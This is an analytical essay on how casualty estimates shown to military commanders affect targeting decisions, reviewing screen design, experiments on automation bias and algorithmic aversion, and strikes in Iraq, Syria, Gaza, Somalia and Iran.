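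Unlike a dice roll, a casualty estimate is relevant to the decision, so a commander who becomes more reluctant after seeing 12 instead of 3 is responding correctly. But the estimate could also shift the commander's view of how much harm the target could justify, even though that limit should depend on the military advantage. For example, a commander who would have accepted up to 8 casualties after reading about the headquarters alone might accept up to 15 after seeing an estimate of 12.

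To prevent this, the screen could first show a description of the target and its military value, and the commander would have to record how much civilian harm would be too much before seeing the estimate. If the estimate exceeded that limit, the commander could still change the limit, but would have to write down why.

This procedure takes time, and the commander may become attached to the first answer. Planners could also exaggerate the military value to get a generous limit. The benefit might be small, because Statman and colleagues found no anchoring effect among officers. The procedure would suit planned strikes, where a minute's delay rarely matters, but would make little sense for a crew under fire.

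The order also matters for recommendations. In the camp protection example from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the officer can act before the software recommends anything, for instance after hearing something on the radio that the software cannot access. The officer can also postpone the decision to gather more information. Both options let officers use their own judgement, provided they know they may.

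### Old and missing data

A zero, a blank and an old number should look different on the screen. A count of 0 civilians from 80 days ago is much weaker evidence about who is there now than one from 10 minutes ago, so the screen should show the count's age. If a strike passed an early level of the US method without a casualty estimate, the screen should show the words "no estimate".

A percentage also doesn't show how many observations it is based on. The calculation for the apartment block uses a 20% chance that the residents are at home. If analysts saw people there on one of five nights, the true chance could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. At 70%, the strike's expected deaths rise from 2.4 to 8.4, which is over the limit of five. If analysts saw people on 20 of 100 comparable nights, the plausible range narrows to roughly 13% to 29%. Both records produce the line "in 2 of 10 such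 strikes about 12 civilians die", so the screen should add "based on 5 nights" or "based on 100 nights".

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB give two examples of how software could handle missing information. Near the camp, the software detects a group of people but can't tell what they are doing. It scores playing and running similarly and digging lower, and requests more information. The officer turns two cameras on the scene and sees children. In the city, the chat assistant detects movement around the vehicle beside the school, but the camera is too far away to identify it. The assistant suggests sending a drone, whose images show wounded soldiers, and then reports that there is no valid target.

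In both cases the software shows a specific gap in the information and a way to fill it. In these imagined scenarios, the extra information always arrives and is always clear. A real commander may have no drone available. The screen should then keep showing the gap, because removing the warning would make the estimate look better even though nobody had learned anything new.

### Completeness against speed

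Every addition so far makes the screen slower to read. Adults read about four words a second. The frequency line for the apartment block and the line about the wrong building together contain 34 words, so they take more than eight seconds to read. In 2003, the operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. In that time, a commander could read those two lines about the headquarters and have less than two seconds left to think. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that year, killing three people. Cummings notes that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training.

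Extra information can make a decision worse. Puscas warns that some explanation tools may increase an operator's workload in intense combat. She also reports that many specialists reject very simple screens because they hide the complexity without removing it.

The European Defence Agency illustrates the problem with a fictional drone operator who has to stop enemy armoured vehicles. Her video is poor, the enemy may jam her signal, and the vehicles are getting closer to her own troops. She can steer the drone herself and risk losing contact, or let its software complete the attack. She chooses the software and confirms the target. The video cuts out several hundred metres before impact, and from then on she can't call off the attack. Her next drone is already waiting, so she has little time to reflect.

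The agency concludes that she had too little information when she made her choice. It suggests showing her an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting the target in those conditions, in a form that would not overload or distract her. That estimate would help with the mission but would not cover civilian harm. In the story, her teammate confirms that the vehicles are far from friendly forces, and nobody mentions civilians. Any figure for civilian harm would have to reach her before she confirmed the target, because she could not act on it after the signal was lost.

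One compromise is to show the information in layers. The top layer for the headquarters could contain the frequency line, the chance of a wrong target and a warning if the data is old. The commander could open a second layer, with the assumptions and alternatives, when there is time. But people may never open it, and a compulsory click, like the one in the submarine interface, does not prove that the officer has read the information.

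Forces can also make some decisions in advance, when there is less pressure. The European Defence Agency calls for setting clear rules of engagement and recovery priorities before the operator loses contact with the drone. Similarly, a lawyer and a commander could decide in the morning to ban attacks near a particular school, so that the operator has one fewer variable to weigh in the afternoon. But the ban wouldn't protect displaced families who had moved into a building the rule didn't cover, so the operator's screen still has to show sudden changes.

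Long quiet periods can also make commanders less attentive. Puscas explains that people can't stay alert indefinitely while supervising a machine, and that their attention suffers most when the machine is reliable. If 99 estimates in a row are zero, the commander may not look properly at the hundredth. Prompts to check the system can help a little, but one expert Puscas interviewed thought the real solution was to give operators meaningful tasks, such as asking the commander to choose between two attacks instead of approving one.

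Training has to cover the display's weaknesses as well as how to operate it. Puscas warns that people tend to carry over habits from an older interface, and that software which keeps learning may behave differently in the field than it did in training. The European Defence Agency wants operators to know when they should not use the autonomous mode, for instance when civilians may be in the area, and what the drone will do if it loses its target. For a casualty display, commanders could practise on old cases in which investigators later established the true toll. Some of the estimates should be badly wrong, and commanders should have enough time to find out why in some cases but not in others.

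## Do people decide better with such information? What the experiments show

Researchers could test a casualty display directly by giving officers the same planned strikes and showing the casualty estimate to a randomly chosen half of them. All the officers would get the same map, target description, legal advice and time to decide. In the headquarters case, they would all read that an apartment block stands next door, but only half would also read "about 12 casualties expected". The researchers would then compare which strikes each group approved, changed or refused.

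Some of the estimates would have to be wrong. Suppose officers make the better decision in 70% of strikes without a figure, in 90% with an accurate figure and in 40% with a misleading one. The display then helps only if fewer than 40% of the estimates are misleading. A test that used only accurate figures would find the rise from 70% to 90% and miss the fall to 40%. (These percentages are invented.)

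The experiments described below tested labels, recommendations and explanations. None of them showed a casualty figure to one group and hid it from another. Some of their results are still relevant to casualty figures, particularly those about information that people can't check for themselves.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Of these experiments, the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, come closest to a direct test. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine. The reluctance was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Critics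 of military AI had mostly warned of the opposite error, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes the comparison, which he made with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap disappeared. (The abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion.)

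The size of the expected harm therefore affected how much the participants trusted the source, so they were not ignoring civilians. But the experiments compared two sources of information, rather than officers with and without a casualty figure.

It is also unclear whether the reluctance was good judgement. Approving a strike on an analyst's word but refusing it on the software's was sensible if the software made more mistakes, and inconsistent if the two were equally reliable. More detail apparently made people readier to act on the software's information, which would save lives only if that information was usually right. Explanations therefore seem to have made participants less cautious, contrary to what some designers may expect, although according to the abstract the explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation.

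Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. He criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating the claim about automation bias until it sounded like established fact, and he wants more research on the conditions that lead people to one error or the other.

### Labels that made no clear difference

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested screen labels like those of Athena AI, the Australian targeting software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of experiments from August and September 2024. The Australian Army funded the experiments.

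The participants were officer cadets. Each played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and took out an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one scene and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip run out. The researchers counted a shot as correct if the person had a weapon and wrong if not.

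Each cadet saw 12 of the 24 clips. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had an incorrect one and the rest had none. The researchers also varied the person's clothing in the first scene and the person's sex in the second.

The first round used clear footage and 54 cadets. The labels made no difference, and the researchers suspected that the footage was clear enough that the cadets didn't need them, so they darkened and blurred the clips and repeated the experiment with 27 other cadets. The table shows how often the cadets decided correctly.

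| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the first scene alone, but they average out to the overall scores for both scenes, 77.6% and 69.4%.)

With blurred footage, the cadets did best when the label was wrong, almost certainly by chance. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of a clip changed the odds of a correct decision, with zero meaning no effect. The estimates for a correct label were 0.00 and 0.44 for the two scenes in clear footage, and 0.14 and −0.27 in blurred footage. The estimates for having no label ranged from −0.55 to 0.29. None of the estimates was statistically significant.

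However, the experiments were too small to rule out a fairly large effect from labels. For example, the estimate for the first scene in blurred footage was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.30, so true values from about −0.45 to 0.73 would fit the data. For a cadet with an even chance of deciding correctly without labels, those values correspond to a chance of between 39% and 67% with them.

The object made a much bigger difference. In the first scene, the estimate for switching from a rifle to a camera was −1.72 in clear footage and −1.67 in blurred footage, with standard errors of about 0.2. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the modelled chance of a correct decision in clear footage is 94% with a rifle but only 32% with a camera. In blurred footage the figures are 87% and 20%. The camera had an unusual shape, and the cadets shot most of the people who carried it.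 A correct label hardly helped, since by the same estimates cadets viewing clear footage would still have held fire on someone with a camera only about a third of the time.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. They report that, in clear footage, cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. These percentages contradict the results for the camera. They make sense if they mean that 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, and 69% of their decisions to shoot. In that case, nearly a third of the shots hit an unarmed person, and the cadets were too quick to fire.

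Most of the cadets felt sure of their decisions even when they had made a mistake, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. They also thought the labels mattered more with the blurred footage, where 45% of the answers about incorrect labels reported a negative effect and 38% of the answers about correct labels reported a positive one.

Half of the labels were wrong, so relying on them was no better than guessing whether a person was armed. Ignoring the labels was the right response, and many cadets reported that they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. A system that is right 95% of the time might influence decisions much more, for better or worse. The researchers suggest using 80% reliability in future experiments.

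The paper lists other limitations. The same actors kept reappearing, the uniforms did not show which side anyone was on, and some cadets felt no urgency. The second group included 12 second-year cadets and the first group had none, so the difference in results between clear and blurred footage is partly due to who was in each group. The labels only named objects, and the cadets never had to weigh a bystander's life against a military gain.

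### Random advice that people followed

In the United States, people given equally worthless advice followed it most of the time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments presented as drone warfare, the first with 135 participants from a university and the second with 423 people online. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

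Each of the 12 rounds worked as follows:

1. The participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rate how confident they felt.
3. A robot gave its own view. It had introduced itself as fallible. Unknown to the participant, it agreed or disagreed at random.
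4. The participant chose again, rated their confidence again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% and 66.7%. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
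|---|---:|---:|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance when the robot disagreed with them. Since the robot disagreed only half the time, the loss of accuracy over all rounds was roughly half as large, about 9 and 12 percentage points.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. An official-looking line of text on a targeting screen could presumably have the same effect.

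People who were less sure of their answers were easier to sway. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent also deferred to it more. Encouragingly, people were less likely to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

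Holbrook's participants may have followed random advice, which the cadets in Australia ignored, because they had less chance to check it. The cadets could watch the person and the object for 20 seconds and could catch the software making an obvious mistake. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. The groups differed in other ways too, since the cadets had military training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

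A commander who reads a casualty estimate is closer to the second situation, with no view indoors and often no later count of the dead. A commander who had guessed 40 and sees 12 on the screen has little reason beyond unease to dispute the software's figure. Holbrook's robot also gave its opinion on a question of fact, whether the people were enemies or civilians. The result therefore applies most directly to a display of doubt about a target's identity. It applies less surely to a casualty figure, because the commander must also judge how much harm is acceptable, which identifying someone as an enemy or civilian does not require.

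Holbrook and colleagues chose the robot's answers at random, so progress in AI since 2024 does not make their result obsolete, though it may have changed how much people trust such advice. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled. An officer who uses good AI tools every day might well have such a view.

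Experience with AI may matter as well as attitude. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on the algorithm. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, meaning they relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course on a targeting system could leave officers more trusting of it than no course would, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

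### Advice on top of a visible toll

Two experiments with cadets are closer to the commander's dilemma because the participants could see that an attack might harm civilians. In both, the researchers varied the advice but always included the information about harm.

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for testing how autonomous systems affect moral decisions and the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

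The AI's advice influenced the cadets when the choice was morally difficult. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, also rose in those situations. But when asked directly, the cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. Even cautious advice therefore seems to have let them feel that the decision was partly somebody else's, as Cummings's idea of a moral buffer would predict.

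Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, put numbers of deaths in front of 62 US cadets. The cadets had spent three months working with an assistant in a command-and-control simulation. For 41 of them the assistant was a robot, and for 21 it was a human. At the end they faced an imaginary war with five options:

| Option | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---:|
| Sacrifice all soldiers, save all civilians | 6 million |
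| Sacrifice most soldiers, save most civilians | 6 million |
| Balance the two | 5 million |
| Sacrifice most civilians, save most soldiers | 5 million |
| Sacrifice all civilians, save all soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant choosing the last option, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant choosing the first option, and they chose a third time.

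When the cadets could see the death tolls but had received no advice, 61% picked one of the three compromises. After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. They were about as likely to change it when the advice came from a robot (49%) as when it came from a human (48%). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

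The recommendation gave the cadets no new facts. They already knew that the last option had the lowest total, so the recommendation must have changed how much that total mattered to them, or how willing they were to act on it. This is good evidence for keeping a casualty figure separate from a recommendation on the screen. A force that showed both together could not tell which one had influenced the commander.

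No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Others may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A choice between millions of deaths also has little in common with a strike on one building. Because every cadet saw the totals, the experiment can't show what they would have chosen with a purely verbal description.

### Do explanations make people check more?

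People had difficulty judging machines' advice long before modern AI. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that applied knowledge collected from human specialists. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* describes a 1987 study in which technicians used such a program to diagnose faults. They had to follow vague instructions, guess the program's aim and correct its course after errors.

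People often treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust an AI's answer, rather than using the explanation to spot bad reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants made choices about food. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

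An officer might therefore record a view of the strike before seeing the figure, as in the procedure against anchoring. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most of them still changed their answer when the robot disagreed, as did about half of Tossell's cadets. Forming a view first probably helps most when people have solid evidence to base it on, such as good drone footage of the apartment block rather than only an address.

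*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to choose between options. Combinations did well when the human was better than the AI, presumably because such people could tell when to overrule it.

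This result mainly concerns programs that recommend a decision, such as "strike" or "do not strike". Such a program could in principle decide alone, so researchers can compare the program, the person and the pair. They cannot make that comparison when a program only reports 12 expected casualties, because it has made no decision to score. The condition for success may still carry over, in which case a casualty figure is likely to help most when the commander knows enough to recognise a wrong one. The experiments give little reason to think that an explanation attached to the figure can replace that knowledge.

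### How could a test score the decisions?

The experiments with clear results tested questions that had a correct answer, such as whether a person held a rifle or a camera, or whether an image had shown enemies or civilians. A direct test of a casualty display needs another standard for judging decisions, because experts disagree widely on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. When asked how many they would accept in an attack on one headquarters, they gave answers ranging from dozens to hundreds.

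Counting refusals would not work. An officer who refused every strike would get a perfect score and would be useless to the army. Asking a panel of experts to vote on each case would only reproduce their disagreement. Researchers could instead choose most of their cases so that reasonable people agree on the answer, and treat the disputed ones differently:

| Case | Estimate on the screen | Correct estimate | Better decision |
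|---|---|---|---|
| Two bombs with an equal chance of success | 12 and 3 | 12 and 3 | Use the smaller bomb |
| A late report mentions families in the basement | 12 | 60 | Delay, or ask for a new estimate |
| Photographs show that the enemy has left and a school has moved in | 12 | 60 | Refuse |
| No less harmful option exists | 60 | 60 | Depends on the officer's own limit |

The second and third cases test whether a number distracts people from the rest of the file. Officers in both groups would get the late report and the photographs. If officers who saw no figure noticed this material more often, the figure would have done harm, even though it was only one line on the screen. Some critics of using numbers in proportionality judgements predict this result, so the cases would be a fair test of their argument.

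In the last case, researchers could score each officer against their own standard. Before the test, officers would state how many casualties they would accept for a headquarters of this importance. One might answer 30 and another 200. Given a correct estimate of 60, the first should refuse and the second should approve, and both would get full marks for doing so.

This method also shows whom a wrong estimate would mislead. If the screen showed 12 instead of 60, the officer with a limit of 30 would approve a strike they would otherwise refuse. The estimate wouldn't change the decision of the officer with a limit of 200, who would approve the strike, or of one with a limit of 5, who would refuse it. An underestimate changes the decision only for people whose limits lie between the two numbers. Researchers who tested only very low or very high estimates would find almost no effect and might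 wrongly conclude that accuracy doesn't matter.

Stating a limit could change how officers decide, since they may feel bound by it. The researchers could check this by asking only half of each group to state one. They could also show officers some strikes twice, a week apart, with the same facts laid out differently. An officer who approves one version and refuses the other has made at least one decision they can't justify by their own values, whatever those are.

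The test would have to be much larger than the Australian experiments. If the figure raised the share of officers who choose the smaller bomb from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 officers in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Having each officer make several decisions would reduce the number of officers needed, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The Israeli experiments had enough people for a test of this size. Another group that saw the figure together with a recommendation would show whether the advice adds anything or leads officers to disregard the figure.

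Researchers should also vary how much time officers have. An officer with ten minutes might compare the figure with the late report, while one with 20 seconds might read only the figure. The test should last long enough for habits to form. If the first 40 estimates were accurate and the 41st was badly wrong, researchers could see whether officers had stopped checking. A session of 12 strikes is probably too short to show this.

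## What happened in wars where casualty estimates were available?

Commanders in real wars have had casualty estimates for more than 20 years. These wars can't replace an experiment, because nobody randomly withheld the estimates from some commanders, but they offer some evidence of how people use the estimates when lives are at stake.

For each strike, it matters what the estimate was, who saw it, how close it came to the actual toll, and what the decider did with it. Outsiders rarely learn all of this, because armed forces usually keep their estimates secret even when they publish a count of the dead. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, covers a Pentagon report on strikes in Yemen in 2025. The Pentagon acknowledged 80 civilian deaths at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Without the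 estimates from before the strikes, readers can't tell whether the problem at the port was a poor estimate, such as two deaths, or the commanders' willingness to accept a strike they expected to kill 80 civilians.

### Iraq and Syria

The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes during the invasion of Iraq with estimated civilian deaths at or above the cut-off of 30, and that Washington had approved all of them.

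The estimates may have restrained planners even though the record shows 50 requests and 50 approvals. Planners knew which strikes needed top-level approval, and they may have dropped or redesigned the weaker proposals before requesting it. If 300 plans had started above the casualty limit and planners had brought 250 of them below it by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour, the record would be the same.

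The best public evidence on the later campaign against Islamic State comes from the journalist Azmat Khan's 2021 New York Times investigation, which was based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties. These assessments can show how casualty estimates went wrong, but they are a poor sample for measuring how accurate the estimates usually were, because officials wrote them in response to allegations of harm.

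The table compares what planners believed with what happened in three well-known strikes by the US-led coalition.

| Strike | What planners believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hawija, Iraq, 2015 | Bombing a car-bomb factory at night would kill no civilians | Stored explosives blew up, killing about 70 people, including civilians |
| Tokhar, Syria, 2016 | Three sites were "staging areas" for Islamic State fighters | The bombs hit houses and killed more than 120 villagers |
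| Mosul, Iraq, 2017 | One bomb would kill two snipers and damage part of a building | The building collapsed and 105 civilians died |

The Hawija figures come from the Dutch defence ministry, whose aircraft carried out the attack. The peace organisation PAX later counted at least 85 civilian deaths. The standard US estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, which caused nearly all the damage at Hawija.

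At Tokhar, the planners were wrong about who was there. According to the part of Khan's investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, the US military reported killing 85 fighters, but the bombs had hit houses. Khan puts the death toll at more than 120. The military later accepted that up to 24 civilians might have died.

US investigators said that nobody involved in the Mosul strike knew civilians were sheltering in the building. They blamed the collapse on explosives that Islamic State had put there, but survivors disputed this.

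These strikes became famous because they went so badly, so they are weak evidence of the typical error. Khan and Anand Gopal got a better sample for their 2017 investigation, *The Uncounted*, by trying to find every air strike in three areas of northern Iraq. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, compared with one in 157 by the coalition's own count.

The gap between the two rates shows why errors in the estimates could persist. A commander who relied on the official count would have concluded that estimates of zero were nearly always right. The gap doesn't directly measure how wrong the estimates were, because both rates are counts made after the strikes.

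Khan's 2021 findings also support the Joint Chiefs' old warning about misidentified targets. The Pentagon's assessments cited misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites she visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

Night attacks may not be safer in general, although they seemed to be for the headquarters. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations in which night attacks accounted for the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that forces may find it easier to locate a suspect at home, where the family is also asleep. The share may partly reflect how many strikes took place at night. But offices empty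 after work while apartment blocks fill up, so a rule that favours night attacks can protect office workers and endanger residents.

### Gaza

By several accounts, Israeli officers had estimates of civilian deaths when they approved strikes on homes in Gaza. Most public information about how they used those estimates comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of their testimony.

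The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, a 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. The officers said that an AI system, also called Lavender, marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. Two of them said that early in the war in Gaza the military would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. It sometimes accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

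The New York Times reported a similar figure in December 2024, saying that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson concludes that Israel accepted more civilian deaths per mid-ranking target than US military tradition allows. She drew on the +972 reporting and her own interviews with US officials. The officials told her that Israel had not broken the laws of war but had moved closer to autonomous processes than the United States ever had. Their legal opinion is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes from an ally.

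The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that its databases are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently, and that it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage for every target. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods were lawful. Both sides agree that the rules changed, but the evidence for the specific limits comes from the testimony and from military records that the newspaper reviewed.

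Abraham's sources said that software estimated how many people were still in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. The New York Times reported that the military often judged how many had left from mobile phone use across the neighbourhood. According to Abraham's sources, officers had watched individual houses to check in earlier wars, but did not do so in this one. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

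Even if exactly half the neighbourhood had left, the estimate of five could be badly wrong. Families tend to leave together, so half the houses might hold ten people and the other half none. Officers also wanted to strike when the suspect was at home. A house with the suspect inside is much more likely to be one whose family stayed, so ten would be a better estimate. If 15 displaced relatives had also moved in, the true number would be 25, but an officer with a limit of 20 would see an estimate of five and approve the strike.

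These errors mostly lower the estimate for the houses officers were most likely to bomb. They would occur even if the neighbourhood average were correct.

If officers followed the reported rules, they needed further approval to strike a junior fighter when the estimate was above 20 civilian casualties. This limit may have stopped or changed some attacks, but no public source gives a number. When the estimate was five, officers seem to have treated it as permission to strike.

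The New York Times also described an order of 8 October 2023 that let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials presented the limit as a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt warned that officers might treat it as a quota. The military removed the daily limit two days after the order.

The effect of displaying an estimate of 12 depended on the limit in force. Twelve was well within the limit of 20 but would have been too high for most strikes in earlier wars. The military reportedly tightened its rules in November 2023, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter. A later fall in casualties would not show how much the new limit helped, because deaths also depended on the number of strikes, the movement of refugees and the course of the ground invasion.

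### Somalia after Project Maven

Israeli officers reportedly used AI to find targets as well as to estimate the harm. The longest comparison of civilian harm before and after a force started using AI to find targets comes from Somalia. It concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. This software did not predict casualties, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about casualty displays.

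*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept also published, compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
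| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

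The higher rate could be partly due to chance. If the fractions in the last row represent 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, an unchanged true risk would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The increase in strikes is also hard to attribute to Maven. In early 2017, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened a rule that required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The number of strikes started rising that spring, months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven already includes some of the effect of the new rules.

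Maven may have played little part at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the programme, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without Maven.

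The casualty counts are uncertain too. Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' Somalia data can mislead people about trends if they ignore its caveats, because it includes alleged strikes that the United States has not confirmed. Official counts, by contrast, can be too low. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child in an April 2018 strike. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of that strike, which concluded that the troops had followed standard procedures.

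Shabibi's data therefore don't show that Maven killed more civilians. They are evidence against the claim that it made strikes safer, since neither the total nor the rate fell. However, both might have risen further without it. The data also illustrate the risk that software, even if it is accurate, increases total deaths by making more strikes possible. If AI halved the deaths per strike but let a force carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by 50%.

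During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven may have detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was in it.

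### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab while classes were in session.

Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same figures for total deaths, children and teachers, citing interviews by Drop Site News. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

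Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that at least 168 people were killed, while Lyngaas, citing Iranian state media, reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that 168 children were killed. One of them may have confused the total with the number of children. Hudson reports that Iranian authorities' figures ranged from 155 to more than 175.

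The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility in 2026.

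Early reporting blamed people rather than AI for the school strike in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that an internet search could have prevented it.

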